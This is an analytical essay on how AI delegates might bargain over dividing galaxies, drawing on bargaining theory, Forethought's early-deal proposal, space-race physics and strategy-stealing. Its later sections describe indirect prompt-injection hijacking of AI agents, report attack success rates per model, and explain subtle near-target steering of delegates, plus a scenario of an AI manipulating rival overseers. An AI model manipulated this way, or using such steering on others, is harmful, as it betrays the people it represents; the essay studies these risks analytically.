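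These space essays use "defence dominance" in a slightly different sense from Fearon. He measures how much an extra point of resources changes the odds of winning, and treats the advantage of holding territory separately. When extra resources change the odds only a little, unequal shares move back towards equality, because a small state has a real chance of conquering a large one and can demand land to keep the peace. A large defender's advantage doesn't have this effect, because a small community can hold its own galaxies but can't threaten to capture anyone else's. Fearon notes that a stronger defender's advantage widens the range of divisions that neither side would fight to change.

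The forum discussion *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* includes the argument that if star systems are much easier to defend than to capture, their owners could in principle keep the starting distribution indefinitely, even a lopsided one. Some systems would change hands through trade or gifts, but the final allocation would still depend heavily on the first one.

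While the communities are still on Earth or in nearby space, small gains in resources might greatly change the odds in a conflict, and a slight edge could grow as it does at slope 1.5. Once the settlers have arrived and built defenses, the result would be very hard to reverse by force. An edge would therefore matter most during a short, early period.

Even if the braking problem keeps an aggressor from ever occupying a distant galaxy, it might still demand concessions for leaving the galaxy alone if destroying it takes far fewer resources than capturing it. In Fearon's model, a higher cost of war for state 2 lets state 1 demand more. Doubling that cost to one unit raises the stable share from 60 to 70 percent when the slope is 0.5.

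### When the weaker side would rather fight

In Fearon's model, the states never go to war, because state 1 can always find a demand small enough for state 2 to accept. This depends on the odds of winning a war changing smoothly as territory changes hands. If crossing a river gives an army a sudden advantage, even the smallest concession on the far bank changes the odds by a large amount, and the weaker side may prefer to fight while it can. The stronger side would like to promise not to exploit the crossing, but both sides know it would break that promise. International relations scholars call this a commitment problem.

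Powell shows that several kinds of commitment problem share one mechanism. The parties are dividing a continuing flow of benefits and cannot commit to future divisions. Each can use its power to lock in a share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits, and the amount each can lock in changes over time. Bargaining breaks down when one round's shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is the amount of benefits the parties preserve by not fighting.

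Suppose two communities share 100 units in every round, and a fight would permanently destroy a fifth of them and give the winner the rest. With even odds, a fight gives each an average of 40 units per round. One community then learns that from the next round its rival would win a fight 80 percent of the time. The rival could then insist on 64 units per round, leaving 36. Even if the rival hands over all 100 units now, a patient community does better by fighting today for an average of 40 in every round. If the rival's odds were going to rise only to 70 percent, the community would keep the peace, because it would still get 44 units per round. In this example, a patient community fights only if it expects its rival's odds to rise by more than 25 percentage points.

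That is a large jump, and Powell doubts that such jumps are common. In his later chapter *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, he notes that a party losing strength can often offset part of the loss by shifting spending towards arms. The best statistical evidence he reports comes from American state politics. De Figueiredo and Vanden Bergh found that Democratic legislators who expected to lose control were more likely to pass laws that make agency policies harder to change. Powell adds that this evidence is of limited use where institutions are weak. A few seats can shift a great deal of power in a legislature only because the rules give special privileges to a bare majority.

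A new delegate could produce a jump of this size. If one community expects its rival to send a much better negotiator next year, it has the same reason as those legislators to lock in terms now. It might press for a permanent settlement, or break off talks and risk the contest, even though both sides would prefer a moderate deal if the rival could be trusted to keep it. An agreement that gave special powers to whoever held more than half of the resources would create another jump, because the percentage point that took a side past half would be worth far more than any other.

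### Giving up power to reassure the other side

A rising state whose promises are not believed can give up some of its future strength instead. In *Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux, 2011), two states bargain over territory and over a separate stock of military resources that determines the odds of war. By giving up some of those resources today, the rising state limits what it can demand tomorrow, so its rival no longer needs to fight first. Chadefaux proves that war then never occurs in this model, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been.

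States have made deals about military power itself. After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, and the United States had announced that it would build one second to none. At the Washington conference of 1922, the Americans agreed to limit their fleet, which Chadefaux reports involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. The European Coal and Steel Community of 1951 went further by putting French and German production of two basic war materials under a common authority, so that Germany's economy could grow without alarming France.

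For value communities, the counterpart would be a leader that caps its computing power, or lets a neutral body run the talks, in return for distant galaxies that give the leader no leverage. A leader would make that offer only if it expected the weaker side to fight otherwise. In Fearon's gradual sequence, the weaker side accepts every slice, so the leader has no reason to give up strength. Chadefaux's mechanism can prevent a war over a sudden jump in power, but it does not stop power from shifting gradually.

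Chadefaux also finds conditions under which the mechanism fails:

- *The valued good is itself the source of power, and the sides differ in patience.* A patient declining state needs a large share of land today to stay strong tomorrow, and an impatient rising state won't give up that much. War can then occur in Fearon's model even when the odds change smoothly.
- *A third party is watching.* Disarming to reassure one neighbour also weakens a state against all the others.
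- *The advantage cannot change hands.* A state can scrap a ship, but it cannot easily give away training, experience or resolve.

An AI delegate's bargaining skill can be shared, although it looks like an advantage of the last kind, because the owner could give the rival a copy of the software. That would close the gap in skill, but the rival could also rehearse attacks on the copy, so the leader would give up more than its advantage in skill.

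Fearon's slide and Powell's wars both depend on the parties being unable to make binding agreements. With the "iron-clad contracts" that MacAskill and Moorhouse expect, the two states in the first example could agree on 55–45 for good. Discounted at 10 percent per round, that contract is worth 5.5 to state 1 and 4.5 to state 2, the same as each gets from the hundred-round slide. But the slide ends with state 2 eliminated, so if state 2 cared about distant rounds as much as near ones, it would much prefer the contract. Its share of the territory under the contract would depend on how well its delegate bargained on the day it signed.

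## One founding settlement and the difficulty of undoing it

A permanent contract would stop Fearon's slide, but it would also preserve every mistake the delegates made. A community whose share grows 1 percent relative to its rival's in each round needs 462 rounds to get from an even split to 99 to 1. One agreement can produce the same split if it covers the whole stake and the losing side still prefers it to no deal. It can also set the rules for later deals. For example, a community that gave its rival the right to draft all proposals could lose the surplus from every later deal.

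### Dealing before anyone knows who is stronger

In the example with 100 units and fallbacks of 40, a poor bargainer could lose at most the 20 units of surplus. Forethought's March 2026 paper on early agreements describes a case where nearly everything is surplus.

In the paper, two great powers, the United States and China, each control 10 units of resources. Each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can take almost everything. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser would fall back to 1. Both powers care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so going from 1 unit to 100 is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 10,000. Each therefore values the gamble the same as 100 units for certain, while an even split would give each 5,000. Giving each side 100 units would make both as well off as they would be without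 a deal, and the other 9,800 are surplus.

Each side would accept any split that leaves it more than 100 units, so a community with a weak delegate could end up with little more than 1 percent of the total. If one delegate took 59 percent of the surplus, as Google's flagship model did on average against Alibaba's, the powers would get 5,882 and 4,118 units. That gap is much wider than the one the same difference in skill produced in the 100-unit example.

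The range changes as the odds move away from even. The surplus figures below are Forethought's, and the other columns follow from the same formula.

| Stronger side's odds of winning | Surplus (units) | Weaker side's share if they halve the surplus | Least and most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 50% | 1% to 99% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 30% | 0.03% to 60% |
| 95% | 3,689 | 18% | 0.02% to 37% |
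| 99% | 879 | 4.4% | 0.01% to 8.8% |

Late in the race, even a perfect delegate cannot get the weaker side more than the amount in the last column. Early on, the odds do not force a lopsided result, but a bad delegate can still produce one. An early deal protects a community against turning out to be the weaker power but exposes it to its own delegate's errors. If the odds were even but one delegate put its side's chances at 10 percent, that delegate would accept about 3,000 units instead of 5,000.

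Forethought concludes that the two powers should make a deal as soon as they can. Neither can predict which way the odds will shift, but any large shift shrinks the surplus. If the odds are even today and will be 90–10 in either power's favour next year, waiting cuts the surplus from 9,800 units to 6,016. The paper shows that the surplus shrinks on average from any starting odds.

Once one side leads, however, the weaker side has to accept a smaller share to settle early. Suppose the leader's odds are 80 percent now and are equally likely to be 70 or 90 percent next year. If the sides always halve the surplus, the leader gets 5,789 units by settling today, or either 5,308 or 6,989 by settling next year. If the leader values every tenfold gain equally, waiting is as good to it as a guaranteed 6,090 units or so. It won't sign today for less, so the weaker side gets at most 39 percent instead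 of 42.

These figures depend on how the communities value resources. For a community with linear values, an even gamble between 10,000 units and 1 is worth about 5,000. Two such communities gain nothing by splitting the total, unless the race would destroy something. If one community is linear and the other values each tenfold increase equally, the linear one will refuse anything below half, while the other will accept as little as 1 percent. The more cautious community has more to gain from an early settlement, but it can also concede a much larger share in the bargaining.

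The two sides might also miss the early window because each holds out for better terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, models two states that must choose between two treaties, one better for each of them. Neither gets the benefits of a treaty until one of them gives in. If state 1 would get a fraction x of the yearly benefits under its preferred treaty and y under the other, the states pay yearly costs c1 and c2 while they have no agreement, and both discount the future at rate r, then any standoff lasts on average

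(x − y) / (r × [1 + c1 + c2 − (x − y)]).

If each of the two treaties splits the benefits 60–40 in favor of a different state, and each state loses a tenth of the total yearly benefit for every year it waits, the average standoff lasts 4 years at a discount rate of 5 percent and 20 years at 1 percent. A state that cares more about the distant future gains more from the better treaty and loses less by delaying a concession. A division of galaxies would last longer than any treaty, so Fearon's logic implies very hard bargaining over it. His states can choose between only two treaties, and delegates that could propose any split might settle faster. Still, a delegate persuaded by a rival to concede first would permanently lose the better terms.

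### Rash and confused sellers

Forethought's main objection to its own proposal is that people would make very large decisions before they were wise enough to make them well. Someone might sell a claim on future resources because they can't imagine wanting more than they have, and later discover many uses for it. Others might sell because they are impatient, under pressure or mistaken about the offer. If AI has replaced most human work by then, they could not earn back what they gave up.

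The paper's example is Russia's privatisation. The sell-off began in October 1992, after President Boris Yeltsin announced that every citizen would receive a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles (about $32) to sell or invest (Los Angeles Times, 1994). According to Forethought, most people were struggling with hyperinflation, knew little about shares and sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, which left a small group of insiders with most of the wealth.

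In a poll reported by The Moscow Times, however, 30 percent of people had sold their vouchers, 46 percent had invested them, and 24 percent had given them away or done nothing. According to another article in the paper, those who sold had no faith in the scheme and preferred a few roubles at once. Early sellers got a poor price. The Moscow Times reported that a voucher cost 3,950 roubles in March 1993, nearly 50,000 a year later and 20,000 on 1 June 1994. Inflation accounts for some of the rise.

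Investing a voucher did not guarantee a fair share either. *Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that investment funds collected 23.2 percent of all vouchers but ended up with a stake in the privatised companies only about a quarter as large. The state and company insiders held much more. So the rules for turning vouchers into shares mattered, as well as people's decisions to sell. A settlement between value communities could likewise grant equal claims and still lead to very unequal holdings.

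Forethought suggests several safeguards:

- *Tests of understanding.* Only people who can show that they grasp what a deal means could enter it.
- *Voiding.* Courts already release people from contracts made under duress or by mistake, but rarely for poor judgement alone. Future judges, helped by AI, could cancel a deal if one side had badly misjudged it given what was knowable at the time. They would have to distinguish such errors from ordinary regret about a bet that went wrong.
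- *A cap.* Nobody could commit more than, say, 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources.

The cap looks the most useful against manipulation because it doesn't require anyone to notice it. It also sacrifices surprisingly little. Forethought proposes the cap for individuals, but suppose it applied to the two powers in the example, and each promised the other 10 percent of whatever it ended up with. The winner would keep 9,000 units and the loser would get about 1,000. To each power, that gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed 3,000 units or so, compared with 100 without a deal and 5,000 with an even split. If a manipulated delegate promised the 10 percent and got nothing in return, the value of its side's position would fall only from 100 to 90.

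The limit would have to apply to the total of all deals. If it only capped each deal at 10 percent of a community's remaining holdings, the community could sign away nine tenths of its original holdings in 22 deals.

Owen Cotton-Barratt proposes going further than voiding bad deals in a reply to *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm 2026), the forum post that introduced the paper. If the parties trust wiser successors to cancel a bad deal, they could write down only general principles of exchange and let those successors work out the terms. This would protect a community whose delegate could not tell what a galaxy was worth. A manipulator would then try to influence how the principles are worded and who interprets them.

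### Terms that outlast the bargain

The United States Constitution contains a founding bargain with special protection against change. When the convention met in 1787, the small states already had an equal vote under the confederation, and Delaware had forbidden its delegates to give that up. In July the convention granted every state an equal vote in the Senate, by a vote of five states to four with Massachusetts divided. Two days before the signing in September, the delegates added a clause to Article V, which governs amendments, so that no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. According to James Madison's notes, they accepted the clause without debate.

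The 1790 census counted about 748,000 people in Virginia, the largest state, and 59,000 in Delaware, the smallest, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. In 2020 California had 39.5 million people and Wyoming 577,000, a ratio of almost 69 to 1, and each state still had two senators. Uneven population growth caused this change without any new negotiation. An ordinary amendment needs the approval of three quarters of the states, but an amendment that took away Wyoming's equal vote in the Senate would also need Wyoming's approval, which it has no reason to give.

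This protection has benefited the weaker parties by preventing a coalition of large states from using amendments to reduce the small states' votes little by little, the way Fearon's stronger state takes territory. A community that had obtained fair terms would want such a clause, but it would hurt one whose delegate had bargained badly. The Senate is also only one chamber of Congress, and seats in the House of Representatives are allocated by population. A settlement over galaxies might have no second chamber to offset the first.

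Great powers have no court above them to enforce such a clause, so Forethought considers technological ways to enforce it. Each side could hand decisions to AI systems that would retaliate against a breach even when retaliation served no purpose, or install systems that would damage their own side if it broke the deal. The two powers could also build an impartial military together, run by AI systems bound to the terms. Forethought is unsure whether any of this would work but is more hopeful than not.

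Such technology would remove a natural check on lopsided deals. Fearon found that unequal agreements are harder to enforce between equally powerful states, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. An enforcer that no one can resist would hold that side to its terms anyway. Agreements that expire or come up for review would be easier to correct, but they would also bring a new contest over power.

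Another commenter on the forum post, OscarD, would avoid dividing the universe into two camps because he worries about war, threats and wasteful competition between them. He would have the United States and China jointly build a single superintelligence, with each country holding some influence over its moral decisions. Trades between the two sets of values would then take place inside one agent. The initial division of influence would shape every later decision, so a small error in bargaining over it could affect them all.

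### Claiming galaxies by getting there first

Communities could also skip the settlement and race to claim whatever they reached first. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, calculated what this would take. Machines would mine Mercury and build a swarm of solar collectors around the sun. Each new collector would help power the mining, so the planet would be dismantled in about 31 years. Electromagnetic launchers would then fire self-copying probes, each carrying a payload of about 30 grams, at every galaxy within reach.

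| Launch speed, as a fraction of light speed | Bright galaxies within reach | Time needed to power the launches |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| 80% | 762 million | 6 hours |
| 99% | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours |

The times differ because the slower probes have to carry much heavier rockets for braking. Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the design. If space contained ten times as much large dust, even leaving our group of galaxies would be difficult.

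A civilisation that arises early can claim far more of the universe than one that arises late. Between communities on the same planet, the lead would be only years, while the journeys would take millions of years. If everyone launches at the same speed and the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, a lead of one day wins every race. But a probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed would reach a galaxy 6 million light-years away about 60,000 years before one travelling at 98 percent. A slightly faster rival could therefore overcome any head start that a community on Earth is likely to have.

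This gives every community a reason to devote more resources to speed. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998), the economist Robin Hanson argued that if no one can enforce property rights in unclaimed systems, only the fastest settlers will remain at the frontier. On a mailing list that March, Wei Dai suggested that this pressure might apply only along the borders between rival regions, but Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long. An agreement to slow down would also be hard to enforce. Hanson pointed out in the same discussion that the effort needed to catch settlers who slipped ahead of the agreed pace would grow roughly exponentially with their lead.

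The resources that a race would burn are also the surplus that a settlement would save. Suppose two communities each own half of one galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Community A spends an amount cA on the race, B spends cB, and each gets a part of the second galaxy proportional to its spending. A then has

(0.5 − cA) + cA / (cA + cB).

When each side spends 0.25 of a galaxy on the race, neither can gain by changing its spending. They split the new galaxy evenly, and each ends with 0.75 of a galaxy. If they had agreed on the same split without a race, each would have had 1. In a negotiation, each side can fall back on 0.75, and they bargain over the half galaxy that the race would have burned. A community with a poor delegate could therefore end up with only 37.5 percent of the two galaxies.

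An early lead does not grow in this kind of race. If the communities start with 60 and 40 percent of the first galaxy, each still spends 0.25 of a galaxy, and the leader's share of the total falls to about 57 percent. If a thousand empty galaxies are at stake, both spend everything they have, and the leader gets 60 percent of the new ones.

That second case also shows why the waste might be small, since the galaxy that the two communities burn is only about a thousandth of the total. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes fly directly from home to almost every target, so even a launch that consumed a great deal of resources would use up little of what the settlers gain. The waste would be much larger if each newly settled galaxy had to spend resources on a race to the next one, as in Hanson's model of short hops.

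The limit on speed also restrains spending, but only partly. Going from 99 to 99.9 percent of light speed takes about three and a half times as much energy per kilogram and, by Armstrong and Sandberg's equations, extends a probe's range by about a tenth. But a community could still use the extra energy to arrive before its rival, or send more ships and escorts. *Space races* (Sandberg 2018) acknowledges that the long-range design is not optimised for speed and that competition could lead to different strategies. Until someone settles how competition would change those strategies, the size of the surplus from a deal between linear communities remains very uncertain.

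Hanson (2008) wrote that behaviour at the frontier will depend on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. An episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast includes an argument, much like Tomasik's, for deciding some things before people are too dispersed to coordinate.

### When communities can no longer talk

The expansion of the universe limits how long distant communities could keep bargaining. Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, calculates how many messages a colony and its home galaxy could exchange before the end of time. A light signal that leaves today can cover at most about 16.6 billion light-years, measured on a map that expands with the universe. Settling a galaxy at distance R with ships that travel at a fraction v of light speed uses up R/v of that budget, and each message uses another R. The number of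 messages is therefore

n = 16.6 billion / R − 1/v.

An offer and its answer take two messages. The last column below applies to a case where the communities start with equal holdings and the weaker delegate loses 0.1 percent of its community's holdings in each deal.

| Colony's location | Distance in light-years | Messages | Deals, at two messages each | Leader's share when contact ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
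| Nearest large galaxy outside our group | 6 million | 2,770 | 1,385 | 87% |
| Nearest separate galaxy group | 11 million | 1,510 | 755 | 77% |
| Perseus–Pisces supercluster | 230 million | 70 | 35 | 52% |

None of these leaders would reach 99 percent before contact ended. Distance protects the community with the weaker delegate from further losses, but it also prevents that community from winning back what it lost in the founding settlement.

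Most colonies would be even more isolated. If settlement spreads at about 26 percent of light speed, colonies in half of the volume it finally covers will never be able to send a signal home. Near light speed, that fraction rises to seven eighths, and colonies in only about 4 percent of the volume could send a message home and get an answer.

The probes could still carry the terms of a settlement to these places. Armstrong and Sandberg expect no more than two rounds of settlement between the original culture and any colony, so a civilisation could keep its colonies' goals much the same. It could also station "police probes" everywhere to prevent unauthorised changes. Since light travels faster than any probe, the communities at home could send amendments to many distant galaxies for billions of years after the launch, but most of the colonies' objections would never reach them.

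Olson's limit does not apply within a group of galaxies that gravity holds together. Communities that share such a group can bargain for as long as they last, so an advantage can keep compounding. If a founding settlement gives each community its own groups, their bargaining eventually stops and their shares stay fixed. If it divides every group between them, the community with the better delegate can keep gaining in all of them. Separate groups would be safer for a community that doubted its delegate, but that community would lose the gains from moral trade that depend on sharing a galaxy.

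## Whether the losing side notices, catches up or stops trusting the winner

A community that has fallen behind a rival can adopt the rival's methods or refuse to deal with it again, but it has a reason to do either only if it knows the terms of their deals were bad.

### When a bad deal comes to light

If a rival promises a thousand chips and delivers five hundred, the losing side can count them and notice at once. Manipulation is harder to spot because a delegate that gives away most of the surplus still gets a deal better than the fallback, and its community cannot see how much more the other side would have conceded. In Anthropic's office market, people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs.

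If a manipulator misled the delegate about what would happen without a deal, signing the deal prevents anyone from seeing that outcome. For example, two communities that agree not to race to build the first artificial general intelligence never find out who would have won.

The losing side can eventually discover that it misjudged what the goods were worth. A probe travelling at 99 percent of light speed needs about 6 million years to reach a galaxy 6 million light-years away, and its report needs another 6 million to come back. A community that sold the galaxy for too little would have to wait about 12 million years for the first direct evidence. A manipulator choosing among several false claims would do best to pick the one that would take longest to check.

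A community could instead study its record over many deals, but the other side's small edge is hard to tell from bad luck. The table uses the yard-sale model, with two communities that start with equal holdings and stake 1 percent of the poorer side's holdings on each deal. It shows how many deals the losing side needs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the edge, if it accepts a 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

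| Stronger side's win rate | Deals needed to detect the edge | Losing side's typical share by then |
|---|---|---|
| 59% | 190 | 35% |
| 55% | 620 | 26% |
| 51% | 15,500 | 1% |

The losing side loses more in total before it can be confident that a smaller edge exists, because halving the edge halves the average loss per deal but quadruples the number of deals needed to detect it. Shrinking holdings don't prove that the other side has an edge, since one trader in this model ends up with nearly everything even when the coin is fair.

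Testing delegates against a simulated opponent, as TERMS-Bench does, would be faster, but the community cannot simulate methods it has never seen. Comparing the terms that several independent delegates get for the same goods would expose one that is weaker than the others, but not a trick that works on all of them.

### Copying the winner's methods

If the losing side notices, it could try to recover by copying the winner. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examines how far this could work in *The strategy-stealing assumption*. He imagines that an AI with its own goals controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control 99 percent, and asks whether humans can expect to end up with 99 percent of the universe.

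An argument by Jessica Taylor suggests that humans can keep their share of influence. If humans start with 99 percent of resources, they can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI, then by symmetry each should end up with as much as the AI, leaving humans with 99 percent. This requires that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Christiano uses this term to mean influence that people can decide how to use later, which matters because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. The groups need a way of finding plans that is as good as the AI's, but they don't need to spy on it.

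If the assumption held for value communities, a 51 to 49 split would stay the same. A community that discovered a better way to train delegates would keep its advantage only until the others found one too.

The assumption covers groups of similar size, so it applies much less well to a community that has already fallen behind. Christiano notes that when a strategy depends on how common one's values are, a minority cannot copy the majority, though the majority can copy the minority. Advantages that come from wealth are similarly hard to copy. A community with a tenth of the resources cannot get the better odds that Boghosian's model gives the richer trader, or the military odds that a large state has under offence dominance.

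Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail. The most important, in his view, is that people may not learn to build AI that reliably pursues their goals. Several others relate to manipulation.

Christiano calls one of them "persuasion as fragility." If a delegate takes its goals from whatever the members of its community want, a rival doesn't need to fool the delegate. It can change what the members want, and the delegate will faithfully pursue the new goal. An AI that only wants paperclips doesn't have this weakness. People could defend themselves by talking to outsiders only under tightly controlled conditions, but Christiano thinks they may not be willing to accept that restriction.

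A simple ideology, such as maximising the complexity of the universe, might also win people over more easily than subtler values. Its supporters could then grow in number by persuasion, and others could not copy them. If it won over a net 1 percent of the remaining outsiders each year, it would grow from half the population to 99 percent in about 390 years. Christiano thinks this asymmetry in persuasion matters more than fragility because it can take effect before powerful AI exists.

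A third exception is value-sensitive bargaining. Christiano supposes that 99 percent of agents hold values X and 1 percent hold values Y. The Y-agents might threaten to destroy the world unless they get half of it, and the X-agents, who want the world to survive, have no matching threat. He has no firm view on how serious this is but can imagine it being "a big deal".

Some communities could copy a rival's methods but would rather not. Christiano observes that an agent without scruples about how it gains resources could pull ahead of one that has them. Even if both sides are willing to deceive, answering deception with deception restores their shares but not the lost value. In the earlier galaxy example, the rival gained 5 units and its victim lost 15. If each side deceives the other in this way, each ends up 10 units worse off.

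Human review of every decision a delegate makes limits what a manipulator can take from a community, but it may also keep the community from matching a rival that lets its delegate decide everything. Wei Dai, whom Christiano credits with two of the eleven exceptions, used chess as an example. A person playing against a superhuman program can see that the program's position is improving and still have no answer except to let another program choose every move.

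Copying a rival's beliefs can even leave an AI open to exploitation. Wei Dai describes an AI that searches for a claim that its rival's human overseers cannot assess and that, if true, would make the AI likely to win a future war. The AI adopts the claim, waits for the rival's AI to do the same, and then demands better terms from an opponent that now expects to lose. This is the false-fallback problem again, except that the victim deceives itself by imitation. Christiano replies that he does not picture one AI literally copying what another does.

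He concludes that the assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to act on, as long as people keep in mind how it might fail.

### Wei Dai's button game

In April 2026 Wei Dai argued that people in AI safety rely on the assumption too readily. Taylor's argument applies to contests with a fixed total to be won, and Dai thinks technological races are clearly not like that. He illustrated the objection with a game between two players, A and B, in which at most one can win.

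| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first and can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing gives A a 60 percent chance of winning and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same options and odds. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance of winning.

On its turn, B would press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing 1.5 and surrendering nothing. A can foresee this, so passing is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A, while pressing is worth 1.8 and surrendering 2. A therefore surrenders, and B wins outright.

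The button works equally well for both players, and A has it first. B wins because A would rather see B succeed than risk ruin, while B gets nothing from A's success. If A cared as little about B's success as B cares about A's, A would press the button and win 60 percent of the time. The more cautious or altruistic player is at a disadvantage because of its values, so it cannot catch up by copying.

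B can also win by convincing A that B's victory is worth more than 1.8 to A, since A surrenders above that threshold. Suppose B's victory is actually worth 1 to A, but B persuades A's delegate that the two sides' values are close enough to make it worth 2. The delegate then gives up a gamble worth 1.8 for a result worth 1. A delegate for a value community has to judge how much its community would like a future run by the other side, and the other side has a strong incentive to exaggerate this.

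Wei Dai also pointed out that the value of mass and energy may grow faster than their quantity if civilisations use black holes. If value grew with the square of the resources, a 51–49 split of resources would divide the value about 52 to 48, and a 90–10 split would divide it about 99 to 1.

Others in the discussion answered that they use the assumption as a baseline rather than take it for granted. They ask why a particular case departs from it and try to estimate by how much. One commenter attributed only two of Christiano's eleven exceptions to the total not being fixed. Another held that once people can align AI, those who care mostly about distant resources face a nearly fixed total, with a few exceptions. Wei Dai replied that a party able to threaten the total would still gain an advantage, even if negotiation were easy and nobody carried out the threat.

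The case-by-case approach is reasonable, and for value communities it gives a mixed answer. A delegate's skill is software, so a rival may be able to match it. But differences in size, caution and how much each side likes the other's values remain even when both sides have equally good delegates.

### How fast an edge fades

Even partial copying can stop an edge from compounding. In the earlier calculations, a constant gain of 1 percent per round eventually produced a 99 to 1 split. If the losing side learns and the gain shrinks by a tenth each round, the gains are 1 percent, 0.9 percent, 0.81 percent and so on, and they never total more than 10 percent. The ratio between the two holdings then never exceeds about 1.105, so the leader ends with about 52.5 percent.

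In general, if the first gain is g and the gain shrinks by a fraction r each round, the ratio approaches roughly

e^(g / r).

An initial 1 percent edge reaches 99 to 1 only if it shrinks by less than about 0.22 percent a round.

But learning takes calendar time, and AI delegates can fit many rounds into a month. The next table assumes that a 1 percent edge halves every four months.

| Frequency of rounds | Rounds before the edge halves | Leader's final share |
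|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 4 | 51.6% |
| Weekly | 17 | 56% |
| Daily | 122 | 85% |
| Hourly | 2,920 | over 99.9% |

With hourly rounds, the leader would hold 99 percent after about 20 days, long before its rival had learned much. Limiting how often existing holdings come up for negotiation would therefore protect the weaker side even if its delegate never improved.

AI developers do catch up with each other, but in a different pattern from the one in the table. One measure of their speed is how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. The gap on its index of general capability was 8 points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and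 7 points. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says the gap on the same index has stayed between roughly three and seven months since the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

Other measures give a similar or longer lag. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that open models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. The forum post *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

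Followers therefore reach any given level of ability within months, but the leader has moved on by then. If an edge in bargaining depends on the gap in ability, a steady four-month lag preserves the edge for as long as progress continues. The edge fades when progress slows, or when further ability no longer improves the terms of a deal. A delegate might reach that point early in simple bargains, where checking the arithmetic and knowing the fallback prevent most losses, but seems less likely to reach it early in arguments about what a distant galaxy is worth.

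Open models are also an imperfect stand-in for a weaker community's delegate, because if a developer sells its best model to everyone, both communities can use it and the gap is zero. The lag matters when the best model belongs to one side or is not for sale.

### Whether resistance to manipulation spreads too

Resistance to manipulation may not spread as fast as general capability. The closest measurements are of agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in emails, documents or other material that an AI agent reads. These tests do not involve bargaining, but they show whether outsiders can turn an agent against the person it works for.

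*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a large public competition in which attackers succeeded in 8.5 percent of about 19,600 attempts on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5 percent of about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5. Across the models, resistance depended more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on capability.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI systems, measured both capability and resistance to hijacking in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 succeeded. When an automated system searched for new attacks tailored to each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other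 open models but not as long as the closed American ones. CAISI had earlier found DeepSeek's models more vulnerable than leading American models.

The two groups overlap in a newer comparison. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) distinguishes attacks that aim at a fixed target from "near-target" attacks, which aim at a wrong result close to the current task. The table gives success rates within three tries on two test suites, AgentDojo and AgentDyn.

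| Model | Weights | Fixed target, AgentDojo | Near target, AgentDojo | Near target, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 1.5% | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | closed | 1.5% | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 2.3% | 32.4% | 32.0% |
| Kimi K3 | open | 1.5% | 16.4% | 35.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 4.4% | 27.6% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | open | 5.9% | 32.2% | 43.4% |

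All six models look safe against fixed targets. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives in to near-target attacks about as often as DeepSeek's open model on the first suite, and twice as often as Kimi K3. Near-target attacks are the better analogue for bargaining, because a manipulator would rarely ask a delegate to hand over everything. It would more often steer the delegate to a deal that looks like the one its community wanted but is slightly worse.

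A lagging community might therefore gain resistance quickly by choosing a model whose developer trained for it, instead of waiting for more capable models. The same evidence implies that general progress won't bring resistance automatically. But if the model is open, a rival can easily get the copy it needs to rehearse its attacks.

### Profiting from a fixed way of acting

A community that cannot match its rival's delegate can still decide whom to trust. Economists model this with one long-lived party that deals with a series of others, each of whom can see its past behavior.

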